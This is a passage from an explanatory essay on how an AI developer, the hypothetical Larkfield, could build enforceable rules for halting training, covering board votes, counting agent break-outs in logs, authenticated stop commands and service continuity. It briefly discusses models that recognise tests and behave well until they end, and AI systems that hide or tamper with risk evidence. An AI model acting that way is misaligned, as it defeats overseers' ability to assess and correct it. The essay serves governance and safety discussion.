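A week later a rival announces a launch, and Larkfield's chief executive asks the board to restart. Six of the nine directors would have to agree, sign a public explanation and wait seven days, while the evaluator could publish its objections. They might still approve the restart. Delaware law gives a board the final say over a company unless its charter provides otherwise, so Larkfield should put the rule in its charter if it wants to bind future directors. They could then change the rule only with shareholders' approval. The board should also promise not to penalise the officer for any halt the rule required.

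### Can anyone measure the danger?

No number measures how dangerous a model is, whereas everyone can see a share index fall. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may one day do much of the company's risk analysis and be capable of hiding evidence. It therefore asks for very high standards of evidence, but Perez considers this a poor answer to a system that can tamper with the evidence.

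Larkfield's rule avoids part of the problem by counting break-outs, which outsiders can check in logs, instead of trying to measure overall danger. It should also treat missing evidence as a reason to halt. If the monitoring fails or nobody completes the weekly test, training should stop until the monitoring works and the test is done, just as a reactor must shut down if its emergency equipment stays broken for too long. Slow harms such as biased decisions can't be counted this way, so people will have to judge them case by case.

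Waiting for perfect measurements would also mean having no rule for years. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that companies should adopt rough commitments early and improve them with experience, as they do with products. Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon afterwards, and his approach suits companies that want flexibility. It is still sensible for short halts, where a badly chosen threshold would waste days rather than billions of dollars.

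### Can a company rewrite its own rule?

The worry that developers will rewrite their commitments is well founded, since Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause in February 2026. Developers can also use exemptions to avoid a commitment. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research counts as safety.

Karnofsky expects companies to revise their rules, and suggests that critics watch how often they do so and whether they resolve the questions they have left open. But a company could revise a rule sensibly for years and then drop it as soon as following it would hurt its business. Larkfield could prevent that by letting its board tighten the rule immediately but loosen it only after 90 days' public notice, and never for a model already in training. A state attorney general could enforce the notice period if Larkfield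 made it part of a formal agreement, as OpenAI did with its safety committee. Only legislation would keep Larkfield from dropping the rule altogether.

### Could easy halts cause harm?

A hacker might impersonate an official and order a shutdown, or an employee might stop a rival team's project out of spite. Perez would require the system to authenticate every stop command and check the sender's authority, using equipment the agent can't control. Railways have a similar problem with passenger alarms, and they fine people who pull them without reasonable cause. A developer should punish only deliberate misuse, because people who fear a penalty for an honest mistake will hesitate to order a shutdown.

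The greater danger is to people who depend on the service. Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as deciding which patients need urgent treatment or authorising payments. Until they can, a developer should be quick to halt training and internal use, and more careful about withdrawing a product. It can limit a risky feature or move customers to an older model while it investigates. If the danger is severe and neither measure contains it, the developer should withdraw the product. Withdrawal will do less harm if customers have already practised working without the product.
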